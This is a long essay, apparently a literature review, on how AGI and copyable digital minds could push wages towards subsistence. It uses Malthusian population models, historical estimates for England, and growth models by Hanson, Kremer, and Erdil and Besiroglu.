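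Hardware may also earn much more than its cost for some time. Korinek and Suh consider a breakthrough that lets computers do many new tasks before enough computers exist to do them. At first, a computer rents for the wage of the worker it replaces. As factories build more computers, rents and wages fall together. Once people have left the automated tasks, their wages start to recover in the work that remains, while computer rents keep falling to the ordinary return on capital. Limits on building chips and power plants would keep rents high for longer.

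### Are workers worse off than before?

*We Won’t be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) analyses an economy in which computing power grows without limit and only the human population is fixed. Machines eventually do all the work that growth depends on. A person then earns the value of the computing power needed to replace them. Employers may leave some less essential work to people, but only at wages below that value, since otherwise they would automate it.

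Human wages stay positive, but their share of income shrinks towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second. The world's computers together can perform about 10^21, as many as a thousand to a hundred thousand brains. One estimate of the long-run limit is 10^54. As computing power grows towards that limit, nearly all income goes to the owners of computing power.

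Yet Restrepo finds that wages are on average higher than before AGI, while Korinek and Suh describe a collapse. These findings are compatible because they use different baselines. In Korinek and Suh's main model, wages are the same with no automation as with full automation and higher in between, so full automation lowers wages only relative to a partly automated economy like today's. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, similarly reply to Restrepo that full automation may benefit workers compared with no automation, but that it is unclear whether workers would gain relative to today's partial automation.

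Even the more favourable comparison depends on there being no fixed factor of production. If people can produce everything they need by themselves, they can ignore the machines and trade with one another, so the arrival of machines can't make them poorer as a group. But if production requires land, people without land have to rent it, and the owners of machines can outbid them. Thompson and colleagues question Restrepo's assumption because scarce inputs, such as rare earth minerals, may still limit growth. They argue that his results hold only if AI can replace materials, space and energy as well as labour.

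They also doubt that computing power will grow as smoothly as Restrepo assumes. For many tasks, they argue, AI costs far more than a human worker and may not become competitive for a long time, which would delay the fall in wages. The long-run outcome might also change, because Restrepo's result requires computing power to grow without limit, and that growth could stop if the cost of AI declines too slowly to justify building more.

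### When a wage no longer covers the cost of living

In the invented example, a human who does the same job as a copy earns about $10,000 a year. If the hardware cost halves, so does the human's wage. Whether a person could live on $5,000 depends on the price of food and housing. The two routes to low wages can reinforce each other, because cheap hardware lowers what people earn while crowding raises the cost of the land they need for food and housing.

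Barnett describes how a large enough population of AI workers could make land so expensive that an ordinary person's wage would not buy enough to eat, since land that grows food could also be used to run computers. The AI workers could need less energy than a human for the same work, even on hardware no more efficient than a brain, because they would not get tired or lose concentration.

Barnett argues that the factor holding wages down changes over time. Soon after AGI arrives, it may be a shortage of factories, roads and other physical capital. The world's computing power doubles every few years, while doubling the railway network of the United States would take enormous effort, so AI workers could multiply much faster than the equipment they work with. People can eventually build more railways, but then the limit becomes land, which they cannot build. Duplicating the whole Earth, with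 all its workers, tools and land, would double its output. Since people can duplicate only the workers and tools, output per worker eventually declines.

Barnett puts the chance that human wages will crash below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100 years. These are personal guesses, not the output of a model, and they cover only wages, not income from dividends, government support or charity.

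Horses show how a worker's pay can fall below the cost of its upkeep while the economy grows. Hanson's paper uses them as an example of how machines can first complement labour and then replace it. Carriages made horses more useful, but cars later took over their work. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a horse's work was worth $3 a day and its feed and stable cost $1. Once a lorry can do the same hauling for 50 cents, nobody will pay more than that for the horse's work, which no longer covers its keep. The horse is still as strong as before, and people may want more hauling than ever.

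Some economists reply that humans will always have a comparative advantage in something, but this doesn't guarantee them a wage high enough to live on. The principle of comparative advantage is that two parties can both gain from specialising and trading, even if one of them is better at everything. Korinek accepts this but points out that horses also kept a comparative advantage in some tasks after the combustion engine arrived, yet their economic value collapsed. Restrepo adds that when one trading partner is far larger than the other, it may produce everything the smaller one does, and its costs then set the prices.

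The comparison with horses fits wages better than incomes. Horses owned nothing, so they had no income once their work was worth less than their feed. Many people own land, houses or shares, and governments can redistribute income, but people who have only their labour to sell are most at risk. *Superintelligence 17*, a set of reading-group notes on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, summarises his discussion "Of horses and men" in similar terms: human labour earns roughly the price of its machine substitutes, perhaps less than a person needs to live, while humans who own capital become very wealthy.

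### What could keep wages up

Technical progress could outweigh both kinds of pressure for a time. In another version of their model, Korinek and Suh let machines do research as well as production. Technology then improves faster and faster, and wages rise without limit along with output, even though labour's share of income shrinks. This version does not include a fixed factor, but they think scarce inputs would probably slow both research and production eventually.

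Barnett also expects progress to keep wages from falling for many years, perhaps long after AGI is in wide use, but he argues that it cannot do so forever. If productivity grew by just 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years, it would increase by a factor of about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Productivity therefore cannot grow at a steady rate forever, but we can infer little from this about the next century.

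Alternatively, people may keep doing work that machines cannot replace. *Superintelligence 17* quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who expects machines always to complement human labour. In his example, a doctor's real value to wealthy patients is as a friend, persuader and motivational coach. As the people who work best with machines grow richer, they can pay more for such services.

In Hanson's model, if people always spend a fixed share of their income on services that only humans can provide, human wages rise with total output even after machines have taken over all other work. Growth is then somewhat slower, with output doubling every 27 months instead of every 18 if human-only work keeps a weight of 0.05 in production.

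In Restrepo's model, enough computing power can replace any kind of human work. An AI therapist that is always available and knows its patient perfectly might make up for lacking a human touch. Human therapists would then have to charge less than the AI costs to run. The disagreement is therefore about whether customers will pay for a service because a human provides it, even if a machine could do it as well. Thompson and colleagues think they will in sport, because people value human struggle and achievement. Korinek also mentions religious services and childcare, but expects demand for many human services to shrink as machines improve and people get used to them.

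Even if Cowen is right, the advantage belongs to biological humans. Concertgoers may pay extra to hear a living pianist. A copy of that pianist could play just as well, but it would compete with every other copy, and its wage would fall towards the cost of its hardware.

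## How quickly population responds to income

Crowding lowers wages only as the number of workers grows, so a high wage can last a long time if the population grows slowly. The population response, γ, measures how much faster a population grows when its members earn more. In farming economies γ was small and each child took years to grow up, whereas copying a mind might take seconds.

### The response in England

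Bouscasse and colleagues define γ with an equation for population growth over a decade:

growth in log population = constant + γ × log income in the previous decade + shocks

The shocks are plagues and anything else that changes the population for reasons other than income. Because γ covers both births and deaths, it combines Malthus's preventive and positive checks.

Bouscasse and colleagues estimate γ, the response of population growth to income, at 0.03 if the working year stayed constant. Even the large rise in English income between 1270 and 1440 would then have raised population growth by only about 3 percentage points a decade. When they allow the working year to change, γ is 0.09, and doubling income adds about 6 percentage points a decade. Both responses are far below what human biology allows, since Malthus's unchecked population grows by 32 per cent a decade. Bouscasse and colleagues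 suggest that births and deaths may not have been very sensitive to modest changes in income, or that richer parents spent more on each child instead of having more children.

How long a disturbance lasts depends on γ and on how strongly crowding affects wages. Suppose a plague leaves the population 10 per cent below its resting level. With a land share of 0.49 and a capital share of 0.23, wages rise by about 6.4 per cent. If γ is 0.09, this adds about 0.6 per cent to the population over the next decade, so the gap shrinks from 10 per cent to 9.4. It continues to shrink by about 6 per cent of its remaining size each decade, and half of it is gone after about twelve decades. The general formula, with β for the capital share, is:

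half-life in decades = log 0.5 / log(1 − αγ/(1 − β))

Bouscasse and colleagues calculate a half-life of 115 years when γ is 0.09 and 356 years when it is 0.03. The second figure has no upper limit because the margin of error around 0.03 includes zero, and a population that does not respond to income never returns to its resting level. They also cite two earlier studies of England from 1540 onward, whose estimates differ about as widely. Lee and Anderson (2002) found a half-life of 107 years, and Crafts and Mills (2009) found 431 years.

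Even a weak response can have large effects if income stays high long enough. Bouscasse and colleagues started from England's population in 1740 and predicted its growth from wages and days worked alone, using their equation with γ at 0.09. The prediction accounts for most of the increase to almost 20 million by 1860.

Over the same period, the fall in the land share slowed the return to equilibrium. By 1860, the half-life had risen from 115 to 240 years, or from 356 to 560 if the working year stayed constant. Additional workers lowered wages less than before, so people had less reason to change how many children they had.

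### Estimates for other countries

Deseau (2023), in *Speed of Convergence in a Malthusian World*, reaches a similar figure for England with a model that separates three responses to higher income: more people marry, married couples raise more children, and more adults survive. In the median of the published estimates for England, a 1 per cent rise in income eventually raises marriage and fertility together by 0.21 per cent and survival by 0.1 per cent. With a land share of 0.5, the gap closes at a rate of 0.5 × 0.31, or 0.155 per generation, which gives a half-life of ln 2 / 0.155, or about 4.5 generations (112 years). Weaker and stronger responses from the same literature give half-lives of 230 and 64 years. The estimates come partly from Lee and Anderson and from Crafts and Mills, so the 112-year figure mostly summarises earlier work on England.

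Deseau compared countries to test whether wages return to a resting level. If they do, income should grow more slowly in countries where it is unusually high. Income estimates for eleven countries between 1000 and 1800 show this pattern. On average, 0.57 per cent of the gap between income and its resting level closed each year, which gives a half-life of 122 years, with a margin of error from 71 to 422. Population figures for 18 countries give a half-life of 147 years.

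These results depend on comparing each country with its own past. When Deseau compares all countries with a single common level, the pull toward that level is too weak to distinguish from zero. The Malthusian model predicts this, since countries with different marriage customs or death rates have different floor wages.

Deseau also finds a half-life of 133 years in 1,000 simulated economies. The large sample makes this estimate very precise, but a Malthusian model generated the data, so the estimate is not evidence that real economies behaved this way.

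Half-lives vary greatly around the average. Deseau estimates a half-life below 50 years for Spain and one of a century or more for England. Estimates for a single country can also differ widely. For example, the responses measured in two studies of Sweden imply half-lives of 48 and 100 years.

A single half-life figure can be misleading, as the German case shows. In *From Malthusian Disequilibrium to the Post-Malthusian Era*, Pfister and Fertig (2020) found that real wages fell steeply between 1730 and 1799 while the population kept growing. Births adjusted only partly to the fall in wages, and the death rate had no long-run relationship with wages. Deseau puts the responses they measured into the half-life formula and gets 58 years, which suggests fairly quick adjustment. Deaths rose when food suddenly became scarce, but these crises did not restore the wage, so a population can be very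 sensitive to a bad harvest without having any effective mechanism for returning wages to a resting level.

### A much faster estimate

Madsen, Robertson and Ye (2019), in *Malthus was right*, conclude that the Malthusian trap was strong almost everywhere. They studied up to 17 countries between 900 and 1870, using population data they had newly assembled.

Madsen and colleagues' summary of their results for VoxEU, a website where economists write about their research, is inconsistent. They put convergence at 2 to 3 per cent a year and the half-lives of population and income at 11 to 12 years. But a gap that closes by 2 per cent a year takes 35 years to halve, and one that closes by 3 per cent takes 23. Deseau's list of published estimates may explain this. Deseau attributes to them half-lives of 29 years for income, 12 for population and 11 for wages. A half-life of 29 years corresponds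 to 2.4 per cent a year, so the convergence rate in the VoxEU column fits the income result, while the half-lives fit the results for population and wages.

Even 29 years is only a quarter of Deseau's estimate, although both studies test whether countries far from their resting level move back towards it. One difference is that Madsen and colleagues combined various historical sources and filled the gaps by interpolation, estimating the missing years from the known ones, while Deseau used the figures as they appear in the original sources. Interpolation produces a more regular series, but the added figures contain no new information about how people responded to income.

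Errors in the data can also make convergence look faster than it was. Suppose a historian overestimates a country's income in 1500 by 20 per cent but gets 1550 right. Income will seem to have fallen back towards normal even if it stayed the same. Deseau tries to limit this problem by leaving out the least reliable figures and measuring changes over at least 50 years.

The statistical methods differ too. Deseau's main method compares each country only with itself, while Madsen and colleagues use one that also draws on differences between countries. Deseau cites simulations in which methods like his tend to find faster convergence, so the choice of method should have narrowed the disagreement, and the data are a more likely cause of it.

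The estimate could be biased in the other direction. If better government raises a country's resting level of income, its income can stay high instead of falling back, and convergence will look slower than it is. Deseau added an index of how developed each state was to allow for such changes, but the half-life fell only from 122 years to 121. The index is a crude measure of institutions, so some of this bias may remain.

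The shortest half-lives are also hard to reconcile with human biology. With a land share of 0.5, a half-life of 11 years requires the population to grow by almost 9 per cent a year when wages are twice their resting level. An unchecked population grows by only 2.8 per cent a year in Malthus's account. Even a half-life of 29 years would require 3.3 per cent, slightly more than Malthus's maximum. Births and deaths could produce such quick adjustment after a small disturbance, but not after one the size of the Black Death. If wages did return that fast, migration or changes in working hours must have caused much of the return.

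Madsen and colleagues have a serious argument against very slow adjustment. If a disturbance lasted for several centuries, wages would drift with every change in technology, and the Malthusian trap could not explain why they stagnated for a millennium. This is a bigger problem for the estimates of 356 and 431 years than for a half-life of 115 years, at which 95 per cent of a disturbance would be gone after five centuries. A half-life of about a century is therefore the most plausible estimate for England, though some other countries may have adjusted in half that time.

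### Copies instead of children

Nobody has measured γ for copyable minds, but the model can show what a much larger value would do. The calculation is easiest in continuous time, with population responding to the current wage, and without capital. A gap between the wage and the floor wage then closes at the rate αγ, so:

half-life = ln 2 / (αγ)

With the English values of 0.49 for α and 0.09 per decade for γ, the half-life is 157 years. This is longer than the 115 years Bouscasse and colleagues calculate, because crowding lowers wages less in the version without capital.

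Suppose, purely for illustration, that copies respond a thousand times as strongly as English farmers did, so that γ is 90 per decade. When the wage is 2.7 times the floor, its logarithm is 1 above that of the floor, and the population grows at a rate of 90 per decade, or 9 per year, doubling in about 28 days. The half-life falls from 157 years to 57 days.

The table shows both populations starting from the same wage. They go through the same sequence of wages and grow by the same proportion, but the copies do so a thousand times faster.

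| Wage, as a multiple of the floor | Population, as a multiple of its starting size | Time for farmers | Time for copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.72 | 1.0 | start | start |
| 1.65 | 2.8 | 157 years | 57 days |
| 1.28 | 4.6 | 314 years | 115 days |
| 1.13 | 6.0 | 472 years | 172 days |

The population doubles in 28 days only at the beginning, because its growth slows as the wage falls. It levels off at 7.7 times its starting size.

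A file can be copied in seconds, but the population cannot necessarily double that fast, because each copy needs a computer to run on. If suitable computers are idle, their owners can fill them with copies almost immediately. Otherwise the population can grow only as fast as factories produce hardware. If the number of available computers can double only every two years, the population takes about six years to grow 7.7-fold, however profitable copying is. That is much slower than in the table but still very fast compared with any human population.

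The adjustment also takes longer if the fixed factor matters less. With an α of 0.1 instead of 0.49, the half-life of the copies' wage is 281 days, and the population has to grow about 22,000-fold before crowding alone lowers the wage from 2.7 times the floor to the floor itself. If computers double every two years, that growth takes 29 years. Wages could fall sooner if buildings and tools ran short, but in an economy that depends little on land or minerals, they may fall slowly even if copying is quick.

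### No golden age after a plague

The slow response benefited English workers by keeping wages high long after the plague. Copies with a half-life of 57 days would have no such long period of high wages. If a disaster destroyed half of them but left their hardware and everything else intact, the wage would rise by 40 per cent, then fall to about 18 per cent above the floor after 57 days and 4 per cent above it after six months. English farmers with the same land share would have taken 157 years to lose as much of the gain as the copies would lose in 57 days.

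The recovery could be even quicker because the surviving computers would be idle, and their owners could restore stored copies within hours. If a disaster also destroyed computers, wages would stay high for longer, since factories would first have to replace the computers.

High wages that last for generations can also change institutions. Bouscasse and colleagues mention the historian Robert Allen's account of how serfdom collapsed after the Black Death, when landlords competed for scarce workers. Workers could use decades of scarcity to gain freedoms that remained after wages fell again. Copies would have only a few months to win a comparable change, although they might also negotiate and organise much faster than medieval villagers.

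### When copying overshoots

So far we have assumed that the number of copies responds to the current wage. In practice, someone has to order computers before running more copies, and wages may have changed by the time the computers arrive. In the equation that Bouscasse and colleagues use, population growth similarly depends on income in the previous decade. This delay caused no trouble for farmers, because their population responded so weakly that only about 6 per cent of the gap closed each decade.

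If the response is strong, the same delay can make the population overshoot its resting level. Suppose investors decide once every period how many copies to make, based on the previous period's wage. The product of α, γ and the length of the period is the fraction of the gap that they try to close each time. If this product is below 1, the population approaches its resting level smoothly. If it is between 1 and 2, the population swings above and below that level, but by less each time. If it is above 2, the swings get larger.

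In the illustration, with α at 0.49 and γ at 90 per decade, overshooting starts when the delay exceeds 83 days, and the swings grow when it exceeds 166 days. The next table shows what happens with a four-month delay when one million copies start out earning 2.7 times the floor wage.

| Time | Copies | Wage, as a multiple of the floor |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 million | 2.72 |
| 4 months | 20.1 million | 0.63 |
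| 8 months | 4.9 million | 1.25 |
| 12 months | 9.5 million | 0.90 |
| Resting level | 7.7 million | 1.00 |

Investors see the high starting wage and order hardware for 20 million copies, but the economy can support only 7.7 million at the floor wage. The wage falls far below the floor, and more than 15 million copies shut down over the next four months. So many stop that the wage rises above the floor again, and investors order more hardware. A human population with the same figures would have suffered a famine, but owners can store copies and restart them later.

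This result assumes that investors never look ahead. An investor who knows that competitors have ordered 19 million machines has good reason not to order another. Public information about orders, or contracts that fix wages in advance, would reduce the overshoot. But investors would still have to guess how many copies others planned to make, and a mistake could affect millions of copies before anyone corrected it.

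Durable hardware would also make mass shutdowns less likely. In the earlier example, a machine costs $10,000 a year, of which $1,000 is for power. Once the owner has bought the machine, it is worth running as long as the copy earns more than the power costs. At 0.63 times the floor, a copy would earn about $6,300 a year, so the owner would lose money on the investment but would lose more by switching the copy off. Investors would stop buying machines, and the population would shrink only as the existing ones wore out. If a quarter of the machines failed each year, the population would take more than three years to fall from 20.1 million to 7.7 million, and wages would stay below the floor throughout.

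Overshooting could therefore lead to a long period of very low wages, with few shutdowns. Mass shutdowns are more likely if wages fall below the cost of power, or if the computers can easily switch to more profitable work. Copies that borrowed to buy their own hardware would also be at risk, because they could no longer repay their loans, and the lender would decide whether to keep them running.

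### Does it matter how fast copies can multiply?

In *Re*, a message to an online mailing list, Hanson (1998) argued that once the population is physically able to grow fast enough, the outcome is "insensitive to just how high" the possible growth rate is. He was replying to the writer Damien Broderick, who thought that the details of the technology could make an enormous difference. An upload might need an expensive supercomputer or just an ordinary PC, or advanced manufacturing might produce brains the size of grains of sand. Hanson replied that such details determine the size of the hardware, the initial number of uploads and perhaps how fast they run, but don't change his main prediction, which is that wages will be at subsistence level.

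The model supports Hanson on where wages come to rest. Without productivity growth, they come to rest at the floor wage, which γ does not affect. With a γ of 9 per decade, the half-life in the illustration is 19 months, and with 900 it is less than six days. The wage settles at the same floor in both cases, provided that delays do not cause growing swings. (Steady productivity growth keeps wages above the floor, but by a smaller margin the larger γ is.)

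English farmers could have multiplied much faster than they did. Even between 1740 and 1860, when the population grew unusually quickly, it increased by 10.4 per cent a decade, about a third of the rate that Malthus considered possible. Their wages could stay high for generations because population responded only weakly to income. Hanson's conclusion therefore requires copying to be fast and to respond strongly to wages. His 1994 argument gives a reason to expect a strong response, since a few willing minds can supply all the copies that investors want to pay for. But if a law fixed the number of copies, high wages would not produce more, however quickly the technology could make them.

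If hardware production limits copying, wages might take years or decades to fall, which leaves people time to save, retrain or pass laws. If there are idle computers, the fall could take a few weeks. When investors respond to old information, faster copying can also cause larger swings in wages and population, even if the average wage stays close to the floor.

Broderick's examples also imply different subsistence wages, in Hanson's sense, which would be far higher for a copy that needs a supercomputer than for one that runs on a grain of sand.

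## Whether growth can outrun copying

Steady progress can keep wages above the floor for as long as it lasts, which is one possible explanation for golden ages like Holland's. How far above the floor wages stay depends on the pace of progress, the land share and the population response.

### The wage under steady progress

Suppose productivity grows at a steady rate μ and the wage has settled at a constant level. Progress pushes the wage up by μ each decade, and a population growing at rate n pushes it down by α × n. The two cancel if the population grows at μ/α. But people raise that many children only if they earn enough. Population growth is zero at the floor wage and rises by γ for each unit that the logarithm of the wage rises above it. Setting this growth equal to μ/α gives:

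log (wage / floor wage) = μ / (αγ)

Bouscasse and colleagues derive the same result for their full model, which includes capital. With the English values of 0.49 for α and 0.09 for γ, productivity growth of 3 per cent a decade gives a logarithm of the wage-to-floor ratio of 0.03/0.0441, or 0.68, so the wage settles at about twice the floor. At that wage the population grows by about 6 per cent a decade, just enough to cancel the effect of productivity growth on the wage. Productivity growth of 6 per cent a decade doubles the logarithm, and the wage settles at about four times the floor.

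People who earn four times the floor wage only because progress continues are still in the Malthusian trap. If progress stopped, their population would keep growing until the wage fell back to the floor.

### How England escaped

After 1760, English productivity grew faster and land became less important. In the estimates that allow for a changing working year, productivity growth doubled after 1810, from 3 to 6 per cent per decade, and the land share fell to 0.22 by 1860. Faster growth alone would have raised the resting wage from twice the floor to four times the floor, and the lower land share alone would have done about as much. Together they raised it to 18 times the floor, according to Bouscasse and colleagues. Actual wages adjust so slowly that by 1860 the resting wage was more than five times what workers earned.

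Crafts and Mills (2020), in *The Race Between Population and Technology*, measured the escape from the Malthusian trap by estimating how fast the population could grow without lowering real wages. They put this limit at 0.4 per cent a year between 1570 and 1760 and 1.5 per cent between 1761 and 1850.

Their limit corresponds to μ/α in the formula, which is the yearly rise in wages there would have been with a constant population, divided by the percentage by which wages fall when the population is 1 per cent larger. The yearly rise increased only from 1.28 to 1.65 per cent, while the effect of a larger population fell from 3.2 to 1.1 per cent. Faster progress alone would have raised the limit to about 0.5 per cent a year, and the smaller effect of population alone would have raised it to almost 1.2 per cent.

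The crowding estimates are imprecise, and 3.2 is several times what a land share of 0.49 would imply. The limits are more credible, because Bouscasse and colleagues' main estimates lead to similar ones. Dividing their productivity growth by their land share gives limits of about 0.4 per cent a year for 1600 to 1800 and 1.7 per cent after 1810, using the 1860 land share for the later period.

England soon needed the higher limit. Between 1770 and 1815, the birth rate rose by almost 6 per 1,000 for reasons unrelated to earnings, mainly because more people married and they married earlier. Better control of epidemics, especially smallpox vaccination, lowered the death rate by about as much between 1780 and 1830. Population growth peaked at 1.5 per cent a year at the end of the Napoleonic Wars.

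Real earnings rose by only 0.15 per cent a year between 1780 and 1840. Crafts and Mills calculate that they would have risen by 1.15 per cent a year without these changes in births and deaths. If births and deaths had changed but the old limit had remained, earnings in 1840 would have been 12 per cent of their 1780 level. Crafts and Mills don't consider this realistic, since births and deaths would have reacted long before earnings fell that far, but it gives a rough idea of how much population pressure industry offset.

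Rough county figures fit this account. Between 1770 and 1840, the population of industrial Lancashire rose by about 370 per cent and real wages there rose by 23 per cent. In agricultural Dorset, the population rose by only 80 per cent, yet real wages fell by a quarter.

The level wages would eventually have reached is less certain. For 1761 to 1850, Crafts and Mills find a population response nearly three times the 0.09 figure, though the part that works through deaths is statistically insignificant. With their figures, the wage would have settled at about 1.8 times the floor, far below 18 times.

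Human births have a biological ceiling, so productivity can grow fast enough to raise wages even when population grows at its maximum rate. Malthus's unchecked population grows by 2.8 per cent a year. With a land share of 0.49, productivity growth of more than about 1.4 per cent a year would more than offset the effect of that population growth, and wages would rise for as long as the productivity growth continued. With a land share of 0.22, about 0.6 per cent is enough, roughly what England achieved after 1810. England's population never grew at close to the maximum rate, and from the late nineteenth century richer families had fewer children.

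### The same formula for copies

In the earlier illustration, copies respond to wages a thousand times as strongly as English farmers did, with γ at 90 per decade. The next table gives resting wages for both populations as multiples of the floor, assuming a land share of 0.49 for each.

| Productivity growth | Population growth that cancels it | Farmers' wage | Copies' wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 per cent a decade | 0.6 per cent a year | 2.0 | 1.0007 |
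| 6 per cent a decade | 1.2 per cent a year | 3.9 | 1.0014 |
| Doubling every year | Doubling every 6 months | Rises without limit | 1.17 |
| Doubling every month | Doubling every 15 days | Rises without limit | 6.6 |

Growth that quadruples the farmers' wage raises the copies' wage to only 0.14 per cent above the floor. If productivity doubles every month, however, the same copies earn 6.6 times the floor. Fast copying alone therefore doesn't guarantee wages near the floor, because wages depend on the ratio of productivity growth to the population response.

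When the wage is constant, output grows as fast as the population, so the logarithm of the wage above the floor equals output growth divided by γ. We can use this to check Hanson's forecasts, which he usually states as doubling times for the economy.

Anders Sandberg suggested that uploads colonising the solar system might each keep getting richer. In a 1999 message, Hanson replied that he expected copying to outpace even an economy that doubled every year.

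The formula supports Hanson's prediction of near-subsistence pay in that case. If output doubles every year and γ is 90, copies earn about 8 per cent more than the floor. But *The Age of Em* predicts that the economy will double every month or so, and with the same γ, copies would then earn 2.5 times the floor. γ would have to be about 870 to keep their pay within 10 per cent of the floor. The faster the economy grows, the more strongly copying must respond to wages to keep pay near subsistence.

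Copies that earn 2.5 times the floor could still see their pay fall, because the floor drops as hardware gets cheaper, as in Hanson's growth model.

The supply of computers also limits copying, since every copy needs one. If productivity doubled every month but factories took more than 15 days to double the number of computers, wages would rise above 6.6 times the floor.

This ceiling is less rigid than the human one because copies can work on producing more computers, whereas a better plough did nothing to shorten childhood. *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, an essay on what emulated people would do to the economy, argues that copies could expand each of the main inputs by directing robots in mines and factories, designing better chips, and making solar power cheaper. A boom in the wider economy would therefore tend to speed up copying. Growth could outrun copying for long only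 if computers were harder to multiply than most other things.

### More minds, more ideas

So far we have assumed that productivity grows at a rate independent of the number of workers. But workers also invent things, and an invention takes the same effort to make whether a thousand people use it or a billion.

In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, Kremer (1993) built a model of world history on this idea. In its simplest version, everyone has the same chance of inventing something, so the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of people. Technology in turn limits how many people the land can support. Each improvement produces a larger population, which makes the next improvement come sooner, so the population's growth rate rises in proportion to its size.

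The record fits this surprisingly well until recent decades. Around the year 1, the world's population was about 170 million and growing by 0.06 per cent a year. In 1900 it was 1.6 billion and growing by 0.8 per cent, and in the 1960s it was over 3 billion and growing by 2 per cent. Across estimates reaching back a million years, population growth was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people.

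Population estimates for the period before 200 BC are uncertain because they come from archaeology and anthropology, but Kremer points out that random errors would make the relationship harder to find. He also compared regions that had no contact with each other for thousands of years. Those with more land, and therefore larger initial populations, had faster technological change.

Three engineers, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, fitted a similar curve in 1960 and calculated, presumably in jest, that world population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. The prediction failed because population growth slowed after the 1960s.

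Kremer's simple version assumes that the population adjusts to new technology at once, so income never rises. He treats this as an approximation that works while people multiply quickly compared with the pace of invention. The approximation must eventually fail for humans, because μ grows with the population while γ stays the same, so the ratio μ/(αγ) increases and incomes rise. In Kremer's full model, progress overtakes the fastest rate at which people will multiply, and population growth then declines as people get richer.

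The assumption fits copies better, at least at first. Farmers in the illustration earn twice the floor once productivity grows by 3 per cent a decade. For copies to earn twice the floor, productivity must grow a thousand times faster, doubling about every twelve weeks. If growth is proportional to the number of minds, a thousand times as many minds would produce that growth. The population would have to double ten times, which might take copies a few years. After that, Kremer's approximation would fail for them too, although they would have less reason than humans to multiply more slowly as they got richer, since a higher wage makes another copy more profitable.

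### Crowding against ideas

Ten doublings are enough only if a mind is as useful for research in a crowded, advanced economy as in a small, primitive one. The economist Charles Jones objected that growth rates did not rise after the Second World War, even though the population did. If new ideas become harder to find, steady growth requires more and more researchers.

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) use research on the United States by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues to estimate how hard it is to raise productivity through research. The estimate implies that a 1 per cent increase in research effort eventually raises productivity by about 0.32 per cent, so doubling the effort raises productivity by about 25 per cent.

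We can compare this figure with the land share. Suppose a constant fraction of copies does research. Doubling the number of copies lowers each one's wage through crowding, and later raises it through better technology. With a land share of 0.49, crowding alone cuts the wage by 29 per cent, but the additional ideas reduce the loss to 11 per cent. With a land share of 0.22, the wage ends up 7 per cent higher than before the doubling.

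The threshold is a land share of 0.32. Below it, more copies eventually raise wages, which pay for more copies and more research, reversing Malthus's loop. Erdil and Besiroglu find the same threshold for output. In their model, growth accelerates if the inputs that investment can increase have a combined weight above 0.68, which leaves less than 0.32 for fixed inputs.

Both numbers are uncertain for copies. The 0.32 describes human researchers in one country, and nobody knows the land share of an economy run by software. Crowding also lowers wages as soon as new copies start work, while a discovery may need years of experiments before it raises output. If copies multiply within months, their wages could fall a long way before research makes up for it.

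### Growth from more workers

Erdil and Besiroglu also ask whether AI could cause explosive growth, which they define as world output growing by more than 30 per cent a year. In one of their arguments, this growth requires no new ideas. Investors build AI workers and the equipment those workers use, the workers produce output, and the economy reinvests part of it in more workers.

In their calculation, a system that matches a human worker costs about $15,000 in hardware, assuming that a brain performs 10^15 operations a second. Growth then exceeds 30 per cent if the economy saves a fifth of its output, a normal rate for Western countries. If a brain performs 10^16 operations a second, the system costs ten times as much, and explosive growth looks unlikely at the hardware prices they used. They expected those prices to halve about every two and a half years.

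Growth that comes from copying workers cannot outrun copying, because doubling both workers and equipment doubles output but leaves output per worker unchanged. Erdil and Besiroglu recognise the problem when they discuss human living standards. People can become richer if a growing number of AI workers serves them, but the AI workers' wages don't rise. We can therefore infer little about copies' wages from a forecast of 30 per cent growth unless it specifies how much of the growth comes from productivity.

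The objections that Erdil and Besiroglu consider would affect wages in different ways:

- **Fixed inputs.** Energy use could grow about a thousandfold before it matched the sunlight reaching the Earth, and built-up land about a hundredfold before it filled the habitable area. They conclude that these limits leave room for explosive growth. But at 30 per cent a year, output grows a hundredfold in less than 18 years, so land could become scarce within a generation.
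- **Slow automation.** A 10,000-fold increase in output would not be explosive if it took 80 years. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that the last tasks to be automated hold back all the others, so much of the growth would come in a rush at the end.
- **Regulation.** Governments could limit the training or use of AI. They doubt that such limits would last, given how much money and military power a country could gain by relaxing them.
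- **Harder research.** If ideas run out faster than Bloom's estimate implies, growth may not accelerate through research. Adding workers could still make output grow quickly, and this is the worst case for copies, whose numbers would rise without the productivity to support their wages.

Erdil and Besiroglu judge each of these unlikely to prevent explosive growth. They put the chance of widespread automation followed by such growth this century at about even, and warn against high confidence in that figure.

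### When copies do the research on copies

The link between numbers and ideas should be strongest in AI research itself, where better software can create more researchers without any new hardware. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) models this with an equation for software quality, A:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is research effort, λ measures how much additional effort helps, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. (This β is unrelated to the capital share.) Suppose every improvement reduces the computing power an AI researcher needs. If software quality, A, doubles, the same computers can run twice as many researchers, so E doubles too. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so growth accelerates if λ is greater than β.

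The paper's calculation uses 0.39 for λ − β. At that value, software quality must double about 8.5 times, a 370-fold improvement, for growth to become ten times faster. The feedback is weaker than in Kremer's simple model, where growth becomes ten times faster when the population is ten times larger. The calculation also assumes that AI does all the research. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), if some essential tasks still need people, those tasks eventually limit the pace and growth slows.

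The same paper compares efficiency improvements to population growth, because they let more AI researchers run on the same computers. Without these improvements the number of researchers is fixed, and since ideas get harder to find, a fixed number cannot keep technology growing exponentially.

For wages, much of the rapid progress in AI software therefore counts as population growth. If a new method halves the computing power a copy needs, existing hardware can run twice as many copies, each as productive as before. Each copy's hardware cost falls by half, and competition can push wages down with it. Progress raises what copies earn relative to their costs only when it makes each copy's work more valuable or gets more output from land, energy and equipment. So even very fast improvement in software would not by itself show that μ is high.

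Nobody has yet measured the feedback for an entire economy. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models AI that improves AI, but leaves it to future work to estimate when acceleration would sustain itself with economic feedback included.

### How long fast growth can last

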